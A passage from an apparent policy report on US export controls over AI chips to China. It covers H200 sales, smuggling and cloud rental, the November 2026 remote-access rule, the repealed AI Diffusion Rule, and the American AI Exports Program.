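BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed America's. This standard is reasonable for someone who expects a long competition, in which the US can stay ahead and also profit from sales. Someone who expects a short takeoff would want the largest possible lead and would find the standard far too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 and similar chips as just below the frontier, but they could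 still be good enough for training frontier models. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Developers have typically used each generation for frontier training for about four years. The H200 came out in March 2024, so it should be useful until about 2028, which covers much of the period in which Anthropic expects the decisive advances.

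IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's giant Colossus 2 data centre had in March. The nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved by May could supply three such projects, but they may not have been delivered. A reader commenting on an Asia Society article wrote that ten approved Chinese firms had received no H200s because Beijing had told them to wait. This is weak evidence, but it matches how Beijing treated the H20.

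### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also obtained American computing power without Washington's approval. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips, or about three times as many as the $10 billion worth of chips in the Fortune commentary.

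Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the difference comes from how the two count trade. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first country it goes to, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as a shipment from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. Price is a better clue, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, about as much as a server with eight advanced AI chips.

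Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in the public figures for 2026. At $400,000 a server, that comes to 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would use well under 1.5 gigawatts. They think re-exports from the US are the largest source, but the public figures they present don't show this. Trade data are good evidence that large numbers of AI servers reach China indirectly, but they can't establish who broke the law or exactly which chips the servers contained.

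Renting chips was simpler and legal. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (Wiley Rein, a law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could use one in Malaysia over the internet. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's overseas cloud access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

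Estimates of the American lead in compute vary widely depending on how they treat these chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that the US will own more than 20 times as much compute as China in 2026. Even modest use of American cloud services could raise China's total by over 60 percent, reducing the ratio to about 13 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1.

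### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting access to advanced chips they can't buy. The rule took effect three days later and also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that rented compute could be used for "training or running of advanced SI models" ("SI" here means AI) that help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave a broader reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

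A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The parent company's nationality counts, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

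In January 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That works out at about 15,800 TPP a chip, the figure for an H100 or H200. The new threshold is therefore about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

About 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, or roughly four server racks, reach the same total. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 300 times as many. But 760 H100s are still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. A company renting 760 H100s could do the same work in about five months, but it could not train a frontier model of late 2026 in any reasonable time.

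The threshold also limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve from abroad. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could serve over 800 million people a month, or about 8,000 per chip. A data centre just below the threshold could serve about 6 million. This limit matters to people who expect slow diffusion because it makes it harder for Alibaba or Tencent to build a large foreign cloud business on American chips. The rule appears not to affect a Malaysian company that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it for Malaysian customers, so Chinese models could still spread even if Chinese cloud companies struggled.

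Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. In principle, a Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This gap in the rule is more useful for adoption than for research, because the scattered chips would work for answering customers' questions but would be poorly suited to training a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

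Data centres inside the US are a larger gap in the controls. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Virginia without anyone shipping it abroad, and SemiAnalysis notes that Chinese companies may build their own American data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the US instead. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would treat remote access as an export and so cover rentals both abroad and in the US.

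The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption makes it easier for Microsoft to keep building in Malaysia than for a Malaysian competitor. The limit on rentals fits the belief that the frontier matters most, while the exemption also protects American companies' share of foreign markets.

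SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies quickly delayed or cancelled after the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

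### Rhodium's two scenarios

BIS will decide the new licences case by case, so the rule could become either a near-ban or a way to manage rentals. Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group model both possibilities. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how successfully China expands its own chip production.

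| US compute for each unit available to China | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The 7 to 1 ratio is the peak in the transactional scenario, probably because that scenario also assumes the US closes the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental before licensed rental grows. The strict scenario starts from 6 to 1. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is, so a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents could count on both sides of the ratio. The US total excludes American companies' chips in other countries, so the ratios may understate what the US can use.

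Someone who expects a short takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would look mainly at the 2027 column. If each country used its compute to run automated researchers, the US could run 12 for every Chinese one under strict enforcement and seven under the transactional approach. That person might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2030 in exchange for the larger US lead in 2027.

The figures for 2030 also support strict enforcement, though, if the aim is to limit China's compute. If the US has 100 units in 2030 under either policy, China has 20 with weak domestic chip production or 33 with strong production under the transactional approach, and 6 or 20 under the strict one. Even if denial guaranteed strong Chinese production and sales guaranteed weak production, which is the assumption most favourable to sales, China would have 20 units either way. On Rhodium's numbers, then, denial can't leave China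 with more compute by 2030 than sales would, however strongly it stimulates Chinese chipmakers.

But these two outcomes would look very different to someone with a long horizon. With strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, most of China's 20 units would run on its own chips, and its industry would be growing fast. With transactional access and weak production, up to 14 of the 20 units would depend on American technology. This assumes that the other 6 are what China has when strict enforcement succeeds and its own production is weak. The second outcome gives the US more revenue and influence, but it requires China's chip industry to do badly despite Beijing's heavy spending, and selling chips to China may not be enough to cause that.

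Goujon and Reynolds think an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Such a mix could combine the disadvantages of both. If Washington keeps threatening to cut off supplies but still approves many sales, China gets compute in the short term and a strong reason to replace American chips.

### What the controls have achieved

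Supporters of the controls say they have kept Chinese models behind. The Hudson Institute, for example, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It attributes much of this gap to American and allied controls. Controls on chipmaking equipment probably contributed more than controls on chips, because a ban on buying from Nvidia can't make Huawei's products worse.

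Brookings attributes China's shortage of compute to a lack of capital as well as export controls. Alibaba's three-year spending plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. China would therefore probably have much less compute than the US even if its companies could buy any chip. But the two causes are hard to separate, since Chinese companies might raise and spend more if they could buy better chips.

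The gap between models hasn't followed the controls closely either. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that the gap should widen as the controls took effect, because more compute helps a country make the discoveries that keep it ahead. A year later, Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch index, compared with an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The American lead seems to have grown only since then. That delay counts against the forecast's timing, but it is weaker evidence of what fully enforced controls would do, because Chinese companies were smuggling and renting American chips throughout that year.

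Events in November 2026 may provide a better test. Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly expect long delays to their next models now that chips are harder to get and distillation is harder to do. Parekh notes that the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, so it will be difficult to tell which restriction caused a delay. Companies may also blame the controls for models that would have been late anyway.

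Critics argue that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient. The Cipher Brief says they gave the US more time but pushed Chinese companies into workarounds and made them less dependent on large amounts of hardware. DeepSeek's V3 model is good evidence for part of this. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, and Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the 2022 controls, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to compensate. They would have had much less reason to do this with ordinary H100s.

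It is harder to attribute all of DeepSeek's efficiency to the controls, because American developers with plenty of chips have also greatly reduced the computing power they need. A more efficient method saves them money or makes a larger model possible. Developers can use such methods on large clusters as well as on small ones, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that frontier AI no longer requires huge numbers of advanced chips, although Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how it encouraged people to argue otherwise. If China doubled its efficiency and kept the method secret, a 7 to 1 American advantage in compute would in effect become 3.5 to 1. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them and restore much of the original advantage.

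### Whether sales create leverage

Chip sales can give the US the influence that Sacks hopes for only if they take business away from Chinese chipmakers. The sales probably won't reduce Huawei's output soon, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. The effect could be larger over a longer period, because Chinese programmers who keep using Nvidia's software have less reason to learn Huawei's, and Huawei earns less money to invest in better chips.

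Gaining this influence would shrink the US lead in compute. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling in 2026, the US would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. Approving sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, would reduce this to less than four times. If other American chip companies also sold comparable products freely, China could obtain slightly more than the US. These figures cover only one year's new compute and assume sales of a chip more advanced than the H200, so they illustrate what a generous sales policy could do to the US lead and don't measure the effect of the January rule.

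Even if Chinese companies become dependent, a seller has limited power over chips it has already delivered, because they keep working after the US stops sales and developers can use them at the frontier for years. An American cloud company can monitor its customers and cut off a rented chip the same day. Renting therefore gives more leverage than selling, which makes Rhodium's transactional scenario more plausible as a long-term strategy than H200 sales. A short-horizon strategist would still worry about what Chinese developers could do with the rented chips before the US decided to turn them off.

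Beijing can see this too, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and, if the Asia Society commenter is right, held up the H200 as well. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could withdraw access to chips, restore it and withdraw it again. Threatening to use leverage may therefore weaken it, because a company that expects to lose its supply will look for another supplier.

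China's control of rare-earth metals also gives it leverage, which may make an American president reluctant to cut off chips in a crisis. Lutnick's remarks about magnets suggest that in 2025 the US let China buy chips partly to obtain supplies it needed.

Lost revenue is a weaker argument against controls while chips are scarce. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how quickly companies can add computing power, and that new factories take years to build. Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell to China, so the controls currently cost it little, and selling to China could leave American researchers with fewer chips. If production catches up with demand, the revenue argument would be stronger, as would the argument that the US should keep Chinese customers from switching permanently to Huawei.

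## The AI Diffusion Rule, from design to repeal

When export controls cover only China, American chips can still be sold almost everywhere else, and Chinese companies end up using some of them. In 2023 the Biden administration therefore began requiring licences for advanced chips going to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia as well. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got its Nvidia chips only after it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. Officials liked the result, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), but it had taken months, and they couldn't negotiate that way with every country and company.

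The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set general terms for the whole world. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544), five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration dropped it on 13 May.

### Tiers, caps and approved operators

The rule put countries into three tiers. The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none, as before. About 150 countries fell in between, and most of the rule's complex provisions dealt with them.

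BIS set limits for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP). Its regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so for Poland, one of the countries in this tier, the cap in chips was:

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That was the total for all three years. BIS would normally have approved licences up to the cap and would have refused them beyond it. But there were other ways to bring chips into Poland. The last column of the table uses a conversion from Harithas (2025), *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

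| Route into Poland | Limit | In H100s | In newer GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, all buyers together, 2025–27 | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | 13,000 |
| The same, after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 99,800 | 26,000 |
| Small orders without a licence, per company per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 450 |
| One approved Polish data-centre company, by 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 | 84,000 |
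| One approved American cloud company that owns the equivalent of 1 million H100s | 7% of its total | 70,000 | 18,000 |

Chips belonging to approved operators didn't count towards the country cap, as BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so the cap was looser than it looked and in effect limited only chips outside approved data centres. Three approved Polish companies could have owned 960,000 H100s between them, 19 times the cap. BIS fixed the cap in computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful.

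Small orders were a possible loophole. Thirty companies buying 1,700 chips each could have brought more H100s into Poland in one year than the cap allowed in three. BIS counted purchases by ultimate owner, so a smuggler would have had to hide the link between the buyers, for example by using shell companies.

Operators could get two kinds of approval. A company based in the US or a top-tier ally could get one authorisation for data centres in every country outside the embargoed group. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the US. A company based in the middle tier, such as G42, needed a separate authorisation for each country.

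All approved operators had to report their chip counts to BIS twice a year, remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and refuse work that supported repression. They also had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and their server rooms could not have windows.

### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models (those whose weights are kept private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). No public model had reached that level in January 2025. BIS would normally have refused to let anyone based outside the top tier receive these weights. American and allied companies could have stored them in the middle tier, but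 only in secure facilities.

Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave the machines that held the weights. If a connection was fast enough for the whole model to leak within six months, they could offer access only through a narrow, monitored interface. For a two-terabyte model, this restriction would have applied to any connection that could send more than about 130 kilobytes a second.

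Anyone could still publish a model's weights, and the threshold for closed models rose automatically as published models improved. DeepSeek publishes its best models, and by 2026 they were less than a year behind the American frontier, so the control would have covered little more than the newest American systems.

### Where the rule relied on frontier compute

Carnegie describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI, selling American products and using chips as leverage. Officials wanted the largest training sites to stay in the US and allied countries, and foreign buyers to accept American security terms in return for access. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, compared data centres with chip factories. The US share of chipmaking fell from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to less than 20 percent as other governments offered subsidies,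 and he feared that rich Gulf states would attract AI in the same way.

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help weapons programmes, hackers and mass surveillance. A person can take those dangers seriously without expecting AGI, but the rule's limits make sense only if the amount of computing power matters. Orders of 1,700 chips needed no licence, even though a hacking group could do a lot with that many chips and an existing model. The rule became strict only for very large clusters, which are especially valuable because they can train and run models nobody has built yet.

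A later Carnegie Endowment article, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), says the rule assumed that greater scale would probably lead to major breakthroughs within a decade. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, told ChinaTalk that the rule's control on model weights was about future risk: "you might call it AGI".

The caps alone would not have kept frontier training out of the middle tier. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about two months. An approved company could have owned far more. In the third quarter of 2026, its limit in a single country would have been 3.5 billion TPP, nearly 90 percent of the roughly 4 billion that OpenAI used for Astra. A separate condition would have stopped such training by barring approved operators from training controlled models outside the top tier without permission from BIS.

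Harithas writes that Washington might think it worth alienating the middle tier if AGI was two or three years away and its spread was very dangerous, but that the same approach could be self-defeating if the aim was long-term control of the world's AI infrastructure. The rule's dates suit the shorter timeline, since BIS set country caps only to 2027. Carnegie expected American leverage to weaken once China could make advanced chips at scale.

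The rule was more compatible with slow diffusion than its critics suggested, though, because it let foreigners use American models over the internet. Goodrich thought Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion on using AI than on building its own. That fits Jeffrey Ding's argument that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. But Goodrich's view assumes that a country can learn to use AI well while renting it. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that DeepSeek may owe some of its efficiency to 15 years of running its own servers, experience that a company that rents everything would lack.

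### Lost sales and offended allies

Ken Glueck of Oracle, which sells cloud services, attacked the plan before it was official. He predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) that the US would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), he added that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent "and hand it to the Chinese". NVIDIA called the rule "sweeping overreach", and Microsoft predicted that it would be a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" (quoted in Townhall, 2025).

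These companies had a lot to lose, and Nvidia earned more abroad than in the US (Fortune, 2025). But the 80 percent figure is hard to believe, because the US and its top-tier allies already had more than 75 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to Harithas, and could keep buying chips without a cap. The stronger commercial objection was about growth. Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that chips meant for such places could not all go to the West instead, because the West lacked the data centres to house them.

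Glueck also proposed, more modestly, that the government identify the sites that can train frontier models and leave ordinary cloud computing alone. He argued that nobody can hide these clusters because they use so much electricity. The proposal would have reduced the paperwork considerably but done less about smuggling, since a smuggler can collect chips from many small sites and assemble the large cluster in China.

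Governments objected to their place in the ranking. The middle tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, along with India, Israel and Switzerland. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy but were placed in the same group as Yemen. Harithas suggests that Washington was also judging how well each country enforced export rules, a judgment that allies in the middle tier were unlikely to welcome.

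Most critics expected these countries to turn to China. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Chinese drones spread around the world after the US limited exports of its own. In April 2025, seven Republican senators similarly warned of "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the rule would encourage countries to build computing systems without American technology. The Cato Institute had a different concern, that developers improve models by studying how people use them and would learn less with fewer foreign users.

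Harithas worried most that middle-tier countries might gradually build a modest AI industry together, good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. They would also have a reason to publish their models, because publishing the weights removed them from American control. China already published more open models than anyone else, so the rule might have pushed developers towards a community that China led.

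### How many chips China could export

Defenders of the rule replied that China had hardly any AI chips to sell. Goodrich said nobody had found a data centre outside China full of Chinese-made chips with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s. Heim searched a database of about 700 AI systems, which recorded the hardware for only 260. He found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910, just under 1 percent of the systems he could check.

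Production figures support them. The Commerce Department thought Huawei could get 200,000 of its top AI chips made in 2025, and Chinese companies wanted all of them. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, and each had been as good as an H100, they would have filled the caps of four middle-tier countries out of about 150.

Buyers would also have had to rewrite software made for Nvidia's chips, and Goodrich doubted that many firms outside the US and China had the skills to do it. A country that wanted to avoid American licences could more easily have bought Nvidia's H20, which the rule left uncontrolled outside the embargoed countries. The comparison with drones is weak mainly because foreign armies could buy Chinese drones straight away, while a Malaysian cloud company in 2025 couldn't have bought 50,000 good Chinese AI chips at any price.

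The defenders were right about the short term, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 was still a small fraction of Nvidia's. But Heim himself said the policy would most likely fail if officials assumed this gap would last. The evidence about chips also doesn't resolve Harithas's worry about open models, because those models can win foreign users for China while running on Nvidia hardware.

CNAS (2025) took a middle position in its public comment. It endorsed the rule's aims, acknowledged the damage to relations with partners, and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

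### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement came with guidance on three subjects, which Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* and Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describe:

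- Using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.
- Exporters might need a licence if they knew that a customer would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- Companies should look for listed warning signs that a buyer planned to pass chips on to China.

Jenner & Block, a law firm, considered the Huawei guidance largely a restatement of existing policy. But the guidance did address the critics' main fear, and in a different way than the Biden administration had. Biden's officials had relied on China having few chips to export, while Trump's officials threatened anyone who used those chips.

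The rule stayed on the books because an announcement can't repeal a regulation. Morrison Foerster says companies were unsure which parts were still valid, particularly the parts that only codified earlier guidance.

The Commerce Department tried to replace Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in February 2026 with a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft sorted exports by size and, unlike Biden's rule, gave no general exemption to close allies. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. Larger projects would have needed permission before applying and would have had to accept American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more, the draft would have required security assurances from the foreign government and investment in American AI infrastructure from the operator.

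This was much more generous in volume than the Biden rule, since 200,000 GB300s have 15 times the computing power allowed under a middle-tier country's cap. But a German company that could have bought freely under the Biden rule would have needed approval, and people who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed burdensome too. The department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reports that a former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine security with global dominance.

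### What survived the formal repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the country caps. It also removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. Earlier licence requirements for the Gulf and Central Asia apply again.

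The most important surviving part of the AI Diffusion Rule is its extension of the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going to any country. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, which almost every maker of advanced chips does. A Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip sold to France therefore remains under American jurisdiction, although it needs no licence. If Washington decides that another country has become a smuggling route, it can require licences for chips made in Taiwan as well as for those shipped from the US.

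BIS also kept a manufacturing exception, which lets private companies in most countries receive advanced chips to develop, produce or store them before sale. Without it, firms that package chips or assemble servers might need licences for parts that are only passing through their factories.

### Belief, diplomacy or sales

BIS complained in May 2025 that the rule was too complex, held back innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Officials could hold these objections whether they expected AGI in two years or in 50. Other opponents of the rule could also object to it whatever their expectations about AGI. Glueck agreed that the US must control frontier development abroad if it could lead to AGI. Sam Altman, whose company aims to build AGI, told senators that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right way to think about exports.

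Diplomacy and simplicity don't fully explain the repeal. Carnegie had proposed changes that would have met many of the complaints, such as moving Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU into the top tier, raising India's cap and dropping the 7 percent limit. It had also proposed cutting the exemption for small orders to about 300 chips. An administration that still cared greatly about where companies trained the largest models could have made these changes and kept the rest of the rule. The complicated draft of 2026 also doesn't suggest that officials valued simplicity above everything else.

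Chip sales and bargaining explain more of the repeal. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and Steptoe, another law firm, expected him to announce large chip deals with the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Licences for the two countries later reportedly required them to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. Carnegie had warned against relying on such deals, arguing that the US government lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of them and might trade away important technology for minor concessions.

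The best evidence of a different belief about AGI is that nothing replaced the rule's control on model weights. That control was the part of the rule most closely tied to future, more powerful models, and it restricted few sales in 2025 because no public model had reached the threshold. An official who expected a decisive system within a few years would have had a strong reason to keep it. David Sacks also rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff in August 2025.

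But the same administration had begun to require licences for H20s a month before the repeal, out of concern about Chinese supercomputers. Someone who expected AGI soon could also support building data centres in the Gulf if American power stations couldn't supply enough electricity. Doubts about a short takeoff probably made the repeal easier, but the objections from companies and governments gave the administration enough reason to repeal the rule even without those doubts.

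## Promoting exports of the American AI stack

On 23 July 2025, ten weeks after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to help American companies sell AI abroad. In the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320, 2025), he wrote that the US must lead in frontier AI and also get American technology, standards and governance models adopted worldwide, but the order's measures concern only adoption abroad.

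### How exports could become influence

Supporters of the programme expect one sale to lead to many others. A foreign government or company buys American chips, cloud services and models early. Its engineers learn the software that goes with them, and local rules and contracts start to follow American standards. Switching to a Chinese supplier later would mean rewriting programs, moving data and retraining staff, so they expect most buyers to stay. American companies would earn money to spend on research, and Washington would gain influence because it could make access easier or harder.

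Their main precedent is 5G. Chinese companies built mobile networks in much of the developing world, and countries that later wanted to remove the equipment faced large bills. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil accept the programme's aim but criticise its design. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published by Just Security, they warn that the same could happen with AI. They think China has too few chips to offer anything as advanced as the American stack, but expect it to combine the chips it can export with other infrastructure and state support.

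An early sale ties a buyer more firmly when switching suppliers is expensive. Suppose a ministry pays an American supplier $10 million a year, and a Chinese company offers the same service for $7 million. If switching costs $12 million, the ministry would need four years to recover the money and will probably stay, whereas it would recover a switching cost of $1 million in four months.

Switching chips is harder than switching models. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, need rewriting and retesting before they run well on Huawei's chips, while a developer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese open models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter attracts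 developers who compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Microsoft. The change is still good evidence that an early lead in models doesn't keep customers who can easily leave.

These Chinese models also run on American chips, so selling chips abroad doesn't ensure that buyers use the rest of the American stack. If a bank in Jakarta ran Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia processors rented from an American cloud company, Washington could cut off the bank's access to the chips but couldn't take away the model, because the bank would have its own copy.

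Even the tie to chips may weaken, because buyers replace their chips every few years and can choose another supplier each time. AI is also getting better at translating software. If AI agents could move a company's code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's in a week, most of the cost of switching would disappear. The theory therefore works best if AI improves slowly, as many of its supporters expect.

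Fear of dependence can drive buyers away too. Winter-Levy and Tawil give the example of France, which put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could access it, France switched to a domestic supplier. Other buyers may use several suppliers from the start. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, described Nvidia's turmoil in November as a threat to the Gulf states' plans because they had bet heavily on one company. Splitting orders between Nvidia and Google would reduce that risk and still keep the money in the US. Adding Huawei would also reduce Washington's influence.

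Exports also bring in little extra revenue while chips are scarce, because a sale in Qatar replaces one in Texas.

Finally, Washington may weaken its influence over other countries by using it. In its November rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export law. Such threats are most effective against countries that already depend on American chips, and they give other countries a reason to avoid becoming dependent. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis, describes a future in which other countries may use American computing power only on Washington's terms. Its main evidence is a draft rule that Washington withdrew, but a government choosing a supplier for the next 20 years might still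 find the argument persuasive.

### From the order to 33 consortia

Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme. In November 2025 the department was still collecting comments. One of them, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, called the programme a strong opportunity to "cement" the American lead over China. On 16 March 2026, three days after withdrawing its draft rule on chip exports, Commerce announced that it would invite proposals, which it accepted from 1 April to 30 June.

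The International Trade Administration, which promotes exports for the Commerce Department, set the conditions in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had to form groups, each led by an American company, that could supply a complete system on a continuing basis. They didn't need a customer yet, but every package had to cover five layers.

| Layer | Examples | Main rule on origin |
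|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No suppliers from "countries of concern" such as China |
| Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Normally at least 51% American-owned; no Chinese models, even open ones |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No suppliers from countries of concern |
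| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms, schools or banks | No suppliers from countries of concern |

Missing the 51 percent hardware threshold doesn't automatically disqualify a proposal. A package built around Nvidia's advanced chips might miss it, because manufacturers in Taiwan make most of those chips. The rule on models has an exception for open models from friendly countries, so a French open model can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it. The ban on Chinese models applies to what the consortium sells, so a customer who has bought only the hardware could still download Qwen.

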